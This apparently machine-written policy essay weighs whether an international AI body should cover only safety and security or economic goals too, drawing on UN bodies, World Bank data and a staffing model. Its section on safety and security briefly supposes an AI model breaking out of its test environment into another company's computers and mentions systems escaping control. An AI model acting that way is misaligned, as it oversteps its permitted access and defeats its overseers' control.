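# The Mandate of an International AI Body: Safety and Security Only, or Economic Goals Too

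## What a mandate is, and which international AI bodies exist

An international organisation's mandate is the founding text in which its member states set out its tasks and powers, normally a treaty or a resolution of the United Nations General Assembly. Since 2023 governments and researchers have proposed many international bodies for artificial intelligence, and a few now exist. The proposers disagree about what such a body should do. Some want it to prevent disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or a system that escapes its operators' control. Others want it to also address how AI divides income between countries, because only a few countries (the "frontier AI states"), chiefly the United States and China, host the developers of the most capable models.

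### What a mandate contains

For a new international body, the useful sense of "mandate" is the legal text that sets its purposes, tasks and powers. UN officials use the word more broadly. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025), part of a reform programme called UN80, defines a mandate as any request or directive for action that states address to the UN's staff. By that definition, the UN's main organs have issued mandates in more than 40,000 texts since 1946.

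Such a text has six parts worth checking separately. The purpose is the reason the body exists. The subject matter is the set of AI systems, and effects of those systems, that the body may examine. The tasks are the work its staff do, such as writing reports, setting standards, inspecting data centres, training officials and paying out money. The powers determine whether governments have to act on that work. The last two parts are the members, who make the decisions, and the budget. The parts may not match. For example, the purpose clause may include shared prosperity while the task list provides for only one meeting a year, so the tasks and the budget deserve more weight than the stated purpose in judging a draft.

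The UN General Assembly adopted rules for drafting its mandates in March 2026, by a vote of 168 to 4 according to UN India (2026). *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (UN General Assembly, 2026) commits states to giving mandates well-defined scopes, objectives and activities, to including review clauses and, "as appropriate", to stating the expected funding. *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (Dodds, 2026) reproduces the full wording.

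The funding clause addresses a real problem. In 2024, more than 15 per cent of the Assembly's resolutions ordered new work "within existing resources", meaning with no new money, and the United Nations found such resolutions over four times as common as in 2000. The width of a mandate, meaning the range of aims it covers, matters when the budget is fixed, because each economist a body hires to track lost export earnings leaves it with one fewer model tester. The blogger casquebleu, in *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review*, disputes that mandates cause the UN's duplication and inefficiency at all. That may be right about the system as a whole, but it does not refute the point about unfunded tasks.

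The breadth of a mandate also affects who takes part. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) examines how broad the agenda should be at the intergovernmental AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. It argues that adding general topics such as misinformation could bring in a much larger group of technology companies and entangle the talks in disputes like those over social media. It recommends a core track on the most advanced systems for the countries and companies that build them, and a second, more open track on public-interest uses. It cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-depleting substances, as a favourable precedent and attributes the treaty's success partly to its clearly defined scope.

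A founding text is also hard to revisit. Under the 2026 rules, a mandate stays valid until the UN has fully implemented it, it expires under its own terms, or states decide otherwise. The Assembly exempted "institution-creating" mandates from its clean-up of old ones. Drafters who want the mandate's scope reconsidered later have to write a review into the founding text. The Assembly suggests a review every three to five years.

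### Safety, security and three economic aims

Safety concerns unintended harm, such as accidents and loss of control over a system, while security concerns intentional harm, such as misuse by criminals or governments, theft of models, and conflict between states. The two are hard to separate. When an AI model under test breaks out of its test environment and gets into another company's computers, its developer has a safety failure and the other company has a security breach. It makes sense to keep the two together, so a *security-only mandate* here means one limited to preventing serious harm from AI accidents, misuse, conflict or loss of control.

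Governments disagree about how serious an AI risk must be to count as serious. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discussed with Goldberg why governments of the Global South see AI's dangers differently from the few countries leading its development. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg that risks also arise far from the frontier, wherever people deploy AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. So even a mandate that leaves economics out needs a threshold for serious risk, and governments will contest it.

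Draft mandates tend to conflate three economic aims that require different mechanisms. If a country earns much of its foreign income from call centres and its clients abroad switch to AI, the country suffers a *deployment harm*. This is an economic loss caused by the use of AI, whether in jobs, export earnings or tax revenue.

One response is to spread the benefits. Other states or companies give the country cheap access to AI systems or computing power ("compute"), or help it with skills, data and institutions, which diplomats call *capacity-building*. This may help the country a great deal, but the amount of help isn't tied to the size of the loss, and the people who gain may not be those who lost their call-centre jobs.

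Compensation is tied to the loss, so somebody has to measure what the country lost, work out how much of it AI caused, and find someone to pay.

The remaining aim is to change who owns the gains, for instance by giving the country a stake in AI companies or a claim on their profits. The country would then receive income even if it had lost nothing and used little AI itself. The usual term, *benefit sharing*, covers sharing AI resources, access to AI systems and money earned from AI. It therefore includes spreading benefits and some forms of ownership, but a promise to share benefits does not include compensating anyone for losses.

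### Four widths

The security and economic aims can combine in four ways. In practice, these differ in what happens to a state that breaks the safety rules.

| Width | What the body is for | Does a state that breaks the safety rules keep its economic benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Security only | Preventing serious harm from AI | The body has none to give |
| Security with inducements | Preventing serious harm; benefits reward those who join and comply | No |
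| Equal rank (a "broad mandate") | Preventing serious harm, and sharing AI's gains or losses | Not settled by the width; the text has to decide |
| Economic only | Sharing AI's gains or losses | The body has no safety rules |

About 400 scientists asked for a security-only body in October 2026. The body would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and an agreement on AI chips, mainly on national security grounds.

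Drafters add inducements when they worry that too few states will sign. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats risk reduction as the main motive for an agreement and the distribution of AI resources as a way to attract states behind the frontier. Giving a benefit only to those who accept and keep stated obligations is called *conditionality*. States can also make their participation conditional on receiving benefits. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many countries behind the frontier will refuse to take part unless they get a share of the benefits, but no negotiation has yet tested this prediction.

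Some drafts fall near the border between two of the four widths. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty body to reduce risks from advanced AI, but also includes a mechanism in its governance for distributing benefits equitably among members. This is an inducement if a member could lose its share by breaking the safety rules, but if the share is a right of membership, the mandate is close to equal rank. Human rights and child protection, which appear in most UN texts on AI, fit under neither security nor economics, and the four widths describe only how those two relate.

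### What exists in December 2026

The United Nations has two bodies devoted to AI governance. Both originate in the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024 (dpa-AFX, 2026). The General Assembly founded them without a vote on 26 August 2025, in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They synthesise existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI in an annual report. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may describe the effects of a policy but may not tell governments to adopt it. The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases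 preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven domains, including economic implications as one and security, systems and the environment as another. The Panel therefore gives economic and security questions equal rank. Because it cannot prescribe policy, it has to persuade governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such panels lose authority when scientific credibility and political legitimacy fall out of balance.

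The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other interested groups that lasts up to two days. Its mandate also gives safety and economic goals equal rank, with a tilt towards economics. The Assembly framed the Dialogue's overall purpose as helping AI serve the UN's development goals and closing digital divides. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is the first of seven topics under that purpose. All the specific economic work in the resolution is about spreading benefits, such as access to applications and skills in high-performance computing. Compensation and ownership do not appear in it, though a delegation could raise either under "social, economic" implications.

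CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the Co-Chairs saw emerging agreement. One covers gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, but none is devoted to catastrophic risk.

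The Panel issues reports and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, but neither can bind anyone. The resolution doesn't let either body make rules, inspect laboratories or hand out funds. The Secretary-General has to support them from existing resources and voluntary donations. I would therefore be careful not to read too much into the fact that no state called for a vote.

States accepted a broad mandate for bodies that could impose very little on them, which is weak evidence that they would accept a broad mandate for a body with real powers.

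One clause in the resolution also leaves the Panel and the Dialogue, despite their broad remit, with no authority over military AI, which a security-only body might well cover. In the second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the commitments in the Compact. The next draft applied them to the resolution itself. By the fourth revision, the text also confined "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to non-military matters, and the Assembly kept that wording.

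Their remit may soon change. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Its Co-Chairs must seek "common understandings on priority areas" before states review the Compact that September. The Assembly may also decide then whether and how the two bodies continue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that, according to the Co-Chairs of the first Dialogue, views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

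Outside the UN, nine countries and the European Union run a network of national AI safety and security institutes. Its members include the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. The network began in November 2024 with a mission statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, in which the institutes' leaders prioritized research, testing and guidance "in line with our mandates". This means each institute still gets its authority from its own government.

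In December 2025 the network's members removed "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network produces technical work. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its first joint guidance document for outside evaluators, which covers matters such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. Of the four mandate widths, "security only" fits the network best, though in a very limited form. The members now present good measurement partly as a way to build public trust and encourage adoption, but they have not taken on the task of sharing AI's gains.

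The newest organisation is the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". This wording suggests that the three goals rank equally, but it doesn't show how the organisation will divide its staff and money among them. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as outside the UN system and lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. At the launch, Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places over five years on behalf of China, not the organisation.

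No international AI body has a solely economic mandate. The nearest candidate is the Global Fund for AI Capacity Development, which UN Secretary-General Guterres proposed in September 2025 in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. The Bridgetown summit on AI safety in November 2026 did not set out to found a new regime.

### An early map of the choice

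*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) included most of these options in its list of eight functions that an international body might perform. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as compute.

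They then marked which functions serve which objectives. For spreading beneficial technology, they marked all four rule-making functions "no". For safe development and use, they marked standards and help with implementation "yes" and access to AI "maybe". Building consensus was the only function marked "yes" for both objectives, which otherwise need different work. The General Assembly later gave the Panel the job of building consensus, which may help explain why states could agree on a broad mandate for it.

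The four institutions that Ho and colleagues sketched show the same split. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence, an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor them, a Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them, and an AI Safety Project would do technical research. Countries could be induced to accept the Governance Organization's rules by the offer of access to safe technology through the Collaborative, though Ho and colleagues called this idea speculative. They also saw two difficulties with the Collaborative itself. Spreading powerful general-purpose systems may spread dangerous ones, and poor countries face obstacles in areas such as education and infrastructure that access alone does not remove.

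Ho and colleagues say little about losses caused by AI. They mention "workforce dislocation" among AI's challenges but place "distributive impacts" with the issues for domestic rules. None of their eight functions is to compensate anyone or to change who owns AI companies, so a drafter who wants either aim has to add a function.

### The order of decisions

The drafter of a mandate first has to decide which harms cross borders in a way that national governments cannot handle alone. Job losses, for example, may be serious but still belong to domestic policy. It makes sense to decide how broad the mandate should be only after that, because an economic goal that addresses no international problem adds nothing but cost. If the mandate includes economic goals, the drafter has to choose between sharing technology, sharing money and compensating for losses, because each needs its own staff, data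 and source of funds.

The next question is whether to give the mandate to one organisation or several, and whether to use new or existing ones. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes how the UN already divides some of the work, with UNESCO handling ethical norms and the International Telecommunication Union handling technical standards. The General Assembly's 2026 rules follow much the same sequence, requiring anyone who proposes a new mandate to submit a concept note that covers the rationale and objectives, then existing mandates, and then activities, costs and a lead agency.

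The concept note does not address who would agree to the mandate. That question comes last because governments and companies can only accept or reject a definite proposal. If the United States or China refused, however, the drafter might have to reconsider how broad the mandate should be.

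## Deciding which economic harms need an international body

AI can cost a country income in many ways, and most of them don't call for an international body. Three questions help to sort them:

1. Does the harm cross borders, meaning that a decision in one country causes the loss in another?
2. Can the affected state repair the harm alone, with its own laws and budget?
3. Does an existing institution already have both the authority and the money to deal with it?

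A harm passes the test if the answers are yes, no and no. Passing means only that the harm needs new international work, which a safety body or another organisation might do. A harm that fails can still be serious, but national governments or an existing institution should deal with it.

The test counts lost sales as a cross-border harm because a government deciding whether to sign a treaty will count them. Economists might still object to counting them. If smoke from a power station drifts over a border, the station's owner ignores the damage, which may exceed the owner's profit. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with an AI system, Manila loses income, but the bank's saving may well exceed that loss. Economists call this loss a pecuniary externality, because it reaches people only through prices and demand, and they generally see no inefficiency in it. The argument for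 acting on such losses therefore rests more on fairness and politics than on efficiency.

A state's ability to repair a harm depends on its legal authority as well as its money. A poor state may have full authority over its electricity grid but lack the funds to extend it. A richer state may be unable to influence a foreign AI developer even if it has the funds. The same is true of institutions such as the World Bank, which can finance a power line but can't order a developer to do anything.

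### A security harm under the test

In April 2026 several AI developers gave a limited group of organisations early access to models that were unusually good at finding software flaws. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that within a few weeks one model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. Another model worked out how an ordinary user could gain full control of a machine through published flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. The early access was meant to get the software patched, but an attacker with the same model could exploit the same flaws.

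This harm crosses borders, since a hospital in Nairobi and a bank in Toronto run much the same software. Each state can patch its own computers, but it can't stop a foreign developer from releasing a dangerous model. According to the Panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Even the United States can't solve the problem alone, because it has almost no means of preventing misuse once a developer anywhere publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

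The Panel found that existing institutions provide no unified mechanism for managing such risks and no comparable evaluation standards across countries. The network of national AI institutes compares testing methods, but it has no power over developers and China is not a member. The harm therefore passes the test for needing an international body.

Many other security harms would fail the test for needing an international body. The Panel describes a case in which robocalls used the cloned voice of a head of state to urge people not to vote in a primary election. If the caller lives in the country holding the election, that country's election law can deal with the calls.

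An advocate of a broad mandate could object that this is a double standard. Nobody has measured a catastrophe from an AI system that escaped its operators' control, so the gravest security harms qualify on the basis of projections, and economic harms arguably should too. The Panel warns of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may get good evidence too late to act on it. The best reply is that harms differ in how much time they leave to respond. A government that loses export income over five years can see the loss in its trade statistics and negotiate in the meantime, but negotiation won't restore a collapsed power grid. This reply seems right for most deployment harms, though less so for those that are hard to reverse, such as the loss of a whole industry.

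### Reading the economic evidence

Much of the published work on AI and jobs estimates exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically do. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of jobs that generative AI could automate at 4.5 per cent in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. Both figures are based on an index by Pawel Gmyrek of the International Labour Organization (ILO) and colleagues, who assessed 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations. The index doesn't count actual job losses. *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), a World Bank press release, describes the same 4.5 per cent of jobs as "at risk", which is a stronger claim than the index supports.

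Studies of job advertisements, trade and company surveys come closer to measuring what has happened. Projections of future effects differ enormously. Among those the Panel collected, a conservative one has AI adding less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years. In a scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while workers' share of income falls from about 60 per cent towards zero.

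Nearly all of this work has a bias that matters for an international mandate. The Panel notes that researchers have mostly studied the United States, Europe, large firms and formal jobs. Databases of online job advertisements, for example, don't capture a street trader in Lagos losing business. The Panel warns that the results may not hold in the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

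### Jobs in countries that sell office services abroad

Call centres, data processing and back-office work have given countries such as India and the Philippines a way to earn foreign income without building factories. In the Philippines the industry employs about 1.3 million people. AI is now good at many of these tasks, so the earliest evidence of economic harm from AI deployment is likely to come from this industry.

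The largest measured fall is in freelance work, where jobs outsourced to developing countries through a major online platform fell by 39 per cent in 2025, according to the World Bank. The steepest falls were in occupations that AI can easily replace. The figure covers only one platform, and it probably overstates what has happened in call centres with long contracts, because clients can stop ordering short freelance jobs overnight.

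A study of job advertisements from about 196,000 firms in South Asia compared occupations with more and less exposure to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Advertisements for occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure fell by 1.6 per cent relative to those at the 25th. The fall was about 20 per cent for the white-collar occupations where AI most readily substitutes for workers. Firms with strong foreign links cut back more than purely local ones, which suggests that some of the loss came from abroad. However, a global slowdown in technology hiring in 2023 confounds these results, because it had other causes, such as higher interest rates, and technology jobs are among the most exposed to AI.

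Other results are weaker. A study of job advertisements from 84 economies between 2021 and 2025 found a clear displacement effect in high-income countries but a small, statistically insignificant one in the rest. Findings on offshoring are also mixed. Some studies find that AI increases it by making foreign workers more productive, but a World Bank background paper by Paulo Bastos and Gaurav Nayyar, which examined US trade in services, found no measurable effect.

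Even a small loss could matter a great deal to these countries. In Kenya, knowledge-intensive services such as finance and information technology provided 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have set themselves up as exporters of services, and youth unemployment in some countries in their region exceeds 25 to 30 per cent.

The harm crosses borders whenever the client is foreign, but it is less clear whether the state can repair it alone. The Panel compares evidence from two countries. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel concludes that national institutions shape the outcome. That is encouraging for a government whose own companies are adopting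 AI, but the Philippine government has no say over the institutions that govern an American bank, and it can't tax the bank's savings. It can retrain call-centre workers, but retraining doesn't immediately replace the foreign currency they used to earn.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) can lend to a country that runs short of foreign currency, and the World Bank can finance retraining. Both mostly make loans, and neither has the task of compensating a country for exports lost to a technology. This harm therefore provisionally meets the test for needing an international body. The losses measured so far are too small and mixed to justify a large permanent programme, but they do justify assigning someone to measure them properly.

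### The low-wage advantage in manufacturing

Many countries have grown richer by using cheap labour to attract factories. If AI makes robots capable of complex work, companies in rich countries may have less reason to build factories in poor ones. The World Bank raises this possibility but offers no measured case of it.

The World Bank's scenarios suggest how much exposure to AI depends on robotics. In the moderate scenario, which the Bank considers more likely, 2.5 per cent of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year, and by 2035 about a quarter of workers in low- and middle-income countries have exposed jobs, though some of those jobs may survive. In the advanced scenario, AI spreads to manual work, so the yearly figure rises to 10 per cent and the share of workers passes one half. Both scenarios assume a rate of progress, so a drafter can use them to see what would follow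 from capable robots, but not to judge whether or when such robots will arrive.

For now, AI is helping some manufacturing exporters. Goods used to build AI systems, such as chips and electronics, grew from about 13 per cent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 per cent by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of these goods by value, according to the World Bank's detailed estimate (about half, according to its overview). The largest suppliers among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. This growth does little to help Ethiopia, which hoped to follow the same path by exporting clothing and shoes.

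If countries did lose the advantage of cheap labour, the harm would cross borders, and a small state would struggle to repair it because no domestic policy can restore the value of that labour once foreign buyers stop needing it. But nobody can yet say how large the harm would be or which countries would suffer it, so the case for assigning it to an international body fails for now. A drafter who worries about it could list robotics and factory relocation among the subjects for the mandate's first review.

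### Profits and tax revenue where developers are based

Very good evidence shows that AI production is concentrated. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the Panel. The United States held 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held 15 per cent. At several steps of the supply chain, a single company has 80 per cent or more of the world market: ASML for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC for making leading chips and NVIDIA for designing AI chips.

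None of these figures measures profit, however. A country can host most of the world's AI computing power while its developers spend more than they earn, and two of the three dominant suppliers are outside both the United States and China. The Panel says only that such concentration can allow firms to charge high prices. It adds that countries that rely on taxing wages may have a fiscal problem if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital.

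The evidence that AI shifts income away from workers is thin and comes from rich countries. Research cited by the World Bank links a doubling of AI innovation in a European Union region to a fall of 0.20 to 0.53 percentage points in workers' share of income, from an average of 52 per cent. This effect is small and concerns regions that produce AI inventions, so it could be different in countries that mainly buy AI.

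If AI moves income from a country's workers to shareholders in the same country, the government can tax those shareholders more without an international body. If the income moves to shareholders abroad, the government can still put a sales tax on the AI services its residents buy. But under the usual treaty rules, it can't tax the profits of a foreign company that has no office or staff there. If it tries to tax those profits another way, it risks trade retaliation from the company's home country.

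The foreign part of the loss crosses borders, and most states can only partly repair it. But governments already negotiate over who may tax multinational companies' profits, an issue much older and broader than AI. An AI body would duplicate those talks with less expertise and no authority over tax law. The question about existing institutions therefore rules this harm out of the body's mandate, though it would have to be reconsidered if the tax talks collapsed or left AI companies out.

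### Slow adoption

The gap in AI use between countries is the best-measured item on the list. The World Bank estimated from web traffic that by April 2025 nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. The estimate undercounts China, where people use other systems, and may count one person with several devices more than once, but the gap is too large for such errors to explain. An internet user in a high-income country was about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, although the share of jobs suited to AI was only about three times as high in high-income countries.

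AI use by companies differs less between countries. The World Bank surveyed more than 4,200 firms with five or more employees in seven countries. On average, about 20 per cent of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34 per cent in the United States. The rates in Kenya and Nigeria were close to the American one. For more demanding uses, such as AI agents and automated workflows, the average was 10 per cent in the six countries and 24 per cent in the United States. The survey leaves out the very small informal businesses where most people in poor countries work.

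Estimates of the economic losses from slow AI adoption are projections. The usual method, which the economist Daron Acemoglu introduced for AI, multiplies the saving on each task by the affected tasks' share of the economy and by the share of firms that will use AI for them. Researchers extended this method to 52 countries and projected that productivity gains in advanced economies would be more than double those in developing ones. Lower adoption accounts for about two thirds of the difference and lower exposure to AI for the rest. The Panel cites IMF analysis that also found fewer exposed jobs and less digital readiness in emerging and developing economies.

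In the most optimistic growth scenario in the World Bank's report, poorer countries keep catching up with richer ones, but more slowly than they would without AI. AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. This shrinks developing countries' lead in growth from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, and their lead in growth per person is smaller still because their populations grow faster.

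The World Bank also projects that the adoption gap will widen from 24 to 46 percentage points by 2035, but this projection deserves less weight because it partly results from the modellers' assumptions. They assumed that adoption would follow the same curve as the internet's and reach 95 per cent in rich countries but only 75 per cent elsewhere by 2055.

Slow adoption fails the test. Most of its causes are domestic. In Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two thirds lack dependable internet access. Some remedies are cheap enough for almost any government. In a study of more than 500 start-ups, telling entrepreneurs how other firms had successfully used AI raised adoption by 44 per cent. Where a country can't afford the expensive remedies, institutions with the authority to help already exist. The World Bank and its partners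 have a programme to bring electricity to 300 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. If the programme runs short of money, the obvious answer is to give it more. Slow adoption could still be a reason to offer countries technology as an inducement to join, but that doesn't require a new institution to fix their electricity supply.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

If a country adopts AI quickly, its hospitals, banks and tax office may come to rely on a few foreign companies. The Panel warns that such countries may gain access to AI while "losing practical control" over its standards and safeguards, and it refers to the ability to coerce countries by withdrawing computing power. It describes in detail how concentrated supply is but reports no measured loss from a withdrawal.

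Most countries import their aircraft and medicines and are better off for it, so dependence alone is not a harm. A country is harmed when a supplier raises its prices sharply, or when the supplier's government orders it to cut the country off. These events can matter even if they are rare, because the threat can be enough to win a concession in an unrelated dispute.

States have some defences. They can buy from several countries, although systems from rival suppliers may not work well together. They can also run open-weight models on their own machines. Anyone may download the weights of these models, and the developer can't take them back. But open models still need chips and data centres, and the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. It considers full self-sufficiency too expensive for almost every country and recommends running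 open models in computing centres that neighbouring countries share.

Spreading AI faster could concentrate power further. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's plans for global adoption would deepen reliance on the companies whose power worries the Panel, because the plans depend on private investment. This warning is fair for programmes that provide access to commercial systems, but it applies less to those that build skills or offer open models a country can run itself.

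Dependence on foreign AI crosses borders by definition, and few states can escape it alone, though regional groups might reduce it. Development banks can help pay for data centres, but no institution has clear authority to stop a government or company from cutting off another country's AI services, so this harm passes the test for needing an international body. It is also the least purely economic of the five harms, because a sudden cut-off could disable public services much as a cyberattack would. A security-only mandate could therefore reasonably include it.

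### Whether markets will spread the benefits anyway

One could accept all this evidence and still see no need for international action, because AI is becoming cheaper. The World Bank notes that prices for developers' older models are falling and that open models also give more people access to advanced AI.

If this continues, a clinic in Malawi may soon be able to afford, without any treaty, what only a rich company can buy today. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, argues that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, because small, cheap tools adapted to local conditions will do. Companies in those countries seem to agree. In the World Bank's survey, they expected AI to raise their productivity by 11 per cent over three years in the most likely case, compared with 7 per cent among American firms.

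The argument is strong against some of the five harms. Falling prices make slow adoption less of a worry, at least where cost is the obstacle, and fierce price competition limits developers' profits on older models, though the owners of scarce chips and data centres may still do well. Falling prices are also a good reason not to build a large international programme to buy access to today's models, which may cost much less by the time the programme is running.

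But price is only one obstacle. ChatGPT has had a free version since its launch, yet 0.7 per cent of internet users in low-income countries were using it. Access doesn't guarantee a benefit either. When small businesses in Kenya received an AI adviser over WhatsApp, those already doing well improved, but the weaker ones did worse than before, apparently because they followed generic advice that didn't suit them.

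More basically, cheap access to AI does not replace lost income. The call-centre worker in Manila competes with AI on price, so each price cut gives the American bank another reason to switch. Suppose a country earns $1 billion a year from call centres and loses $200 million of it, while its own companies spend $20 million a year on AI. If the price of AI falls by 90 per cent, those companies save $18 million on the same amount of use. The other $182 million would have to come from new uses of cheap AI. Over a decade that may well happen in many countries, but the gains might go to farmers and software firms while the former call-centre workers get nothing, and the government has to pay for imports and service its debts in the meantime.

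So the market argument weakens the case for international action on access, but it doesn't address the loss of export income. Access could also still be cut off, because a provider can switch off a cheap service as easily as an expensive one.

### Which harms pass

| Harm | State of the evidence | Crosses borders? | Can the state repair it alone? | Does an institution have the authority and money? | Result |
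|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped or misused AI system | Dangerous abilities demonstrated; catastrophe projected | Yes | No | No | Passes |
| Lost jobs in office-service exports | Some measured falls; studies disagree | Yes | It can retrain workers but not quickly replace the export income | Loans only | Passes provisionally |
| Lost low-wage advantage in manufacturing | Projection only | It would | Probably not | Unclear until the harm's size is known | Fails for now |
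| Profits and tax revenue gathering abroad | Concentration of production measured; profits not | Partly | Partly | International tax talks are the place for it | Fails unless those talks fail |
| Slow adoption | Gap in use measured; cost projected | Mostly no | Often, though the poorest states lack money | Yes, though funds may be short | Fails |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | Concentration of supply measured; no measured loss from a cut-off | Yes | Rarely | Some money, no clear authority | Passes |

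## The case for confining the body to safety and security

Three harms passed the test for needing an international body. A security-only mandate would cover escaped or misused AI systems and could cover a sudden cut-off by a foreign supplier, but it would leave out lost export income from office services. Supporters of the narrow mandate can accept that this loss is real, but they have to show either that adding it to the mandate would make the body worse at preventing disasters or that another institution should deal with it.

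Chinese and Western AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, outlined a body of this kind at a meeting in Venice, in a statement reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The body would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of precautions: registering models, disclosing information about them, and setting tripwires, or warning levels that trigger action. Later it could verify compliance, and states could make access to their markets depend on it. The scientists did not give the body the job of sharing income or technology. Its rules could still be enforced by economic means, however, since refusing market access is an economic penalty.

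The arguments for limiting the body to safety and security concern its focus, the participation of powerful states, the speed of negotiation, its technical credibility, and existing economic institutions.

### Focus

The results of good safety work are hard to see. If the body's testers find a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, no accident follows, and a finance minister reading the annual report can't tell whether the testing prevented an accident or there would have been none anyway. It is easier for the minister to see how many officials took a training course.

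*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, examines how employers should reward people who do several tasks at once. Because an employee's time and attention are limited, rewarding measured results draws effort away from tasks that are hard to measure, even when those tasks matter more. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the tests leave out. Holmström and Milgrom found that the employer may do better to pay a flat salary, or to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else.

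International officials seldom earn bonuses, but they want promotion, reappointment and a bigger budget. The second part of *The Economics of Career Concerns* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole, models officials with such motives, who work hard to look able. When an agency has many tasks, outsiders learn less about an official's ability from its results, so hard work does less for the official's reputation and total effort tends to fall. Effort can fall further if outsiders don't know which tasks the agency is really pursuing. A mandate that gives safety and shared prosperity equal rank, without saying how to choose between them, could create that uncertainty.

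An example with invented numbers shows how a body can divide its effort badly. Suppose it has 100 staff, who either test AI models or train officials from poorer countries. The value of the testing is 20 times the square root of the number of testers, and the value of the training is 10 times the square root of the number of trainers, so each extra person adds less than the one before. Members who could see everything would want 80 testers and 20 trainers.

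Now suppose members notice all the value of the training but only a quarter of the value of the testing. A director who wants to impress them will do the reverse and assign 80 people to training.

| Mandate | Testers | Trainers | Value of testing | Value of training | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security only | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Broad, with the staff members would want | 80 | 20 | 179 | 45 | 224 |
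| Broad, with the staff that impresses members | 20 | 80 | 89 | 89 | 179 |

(The totals use unrounded values.)

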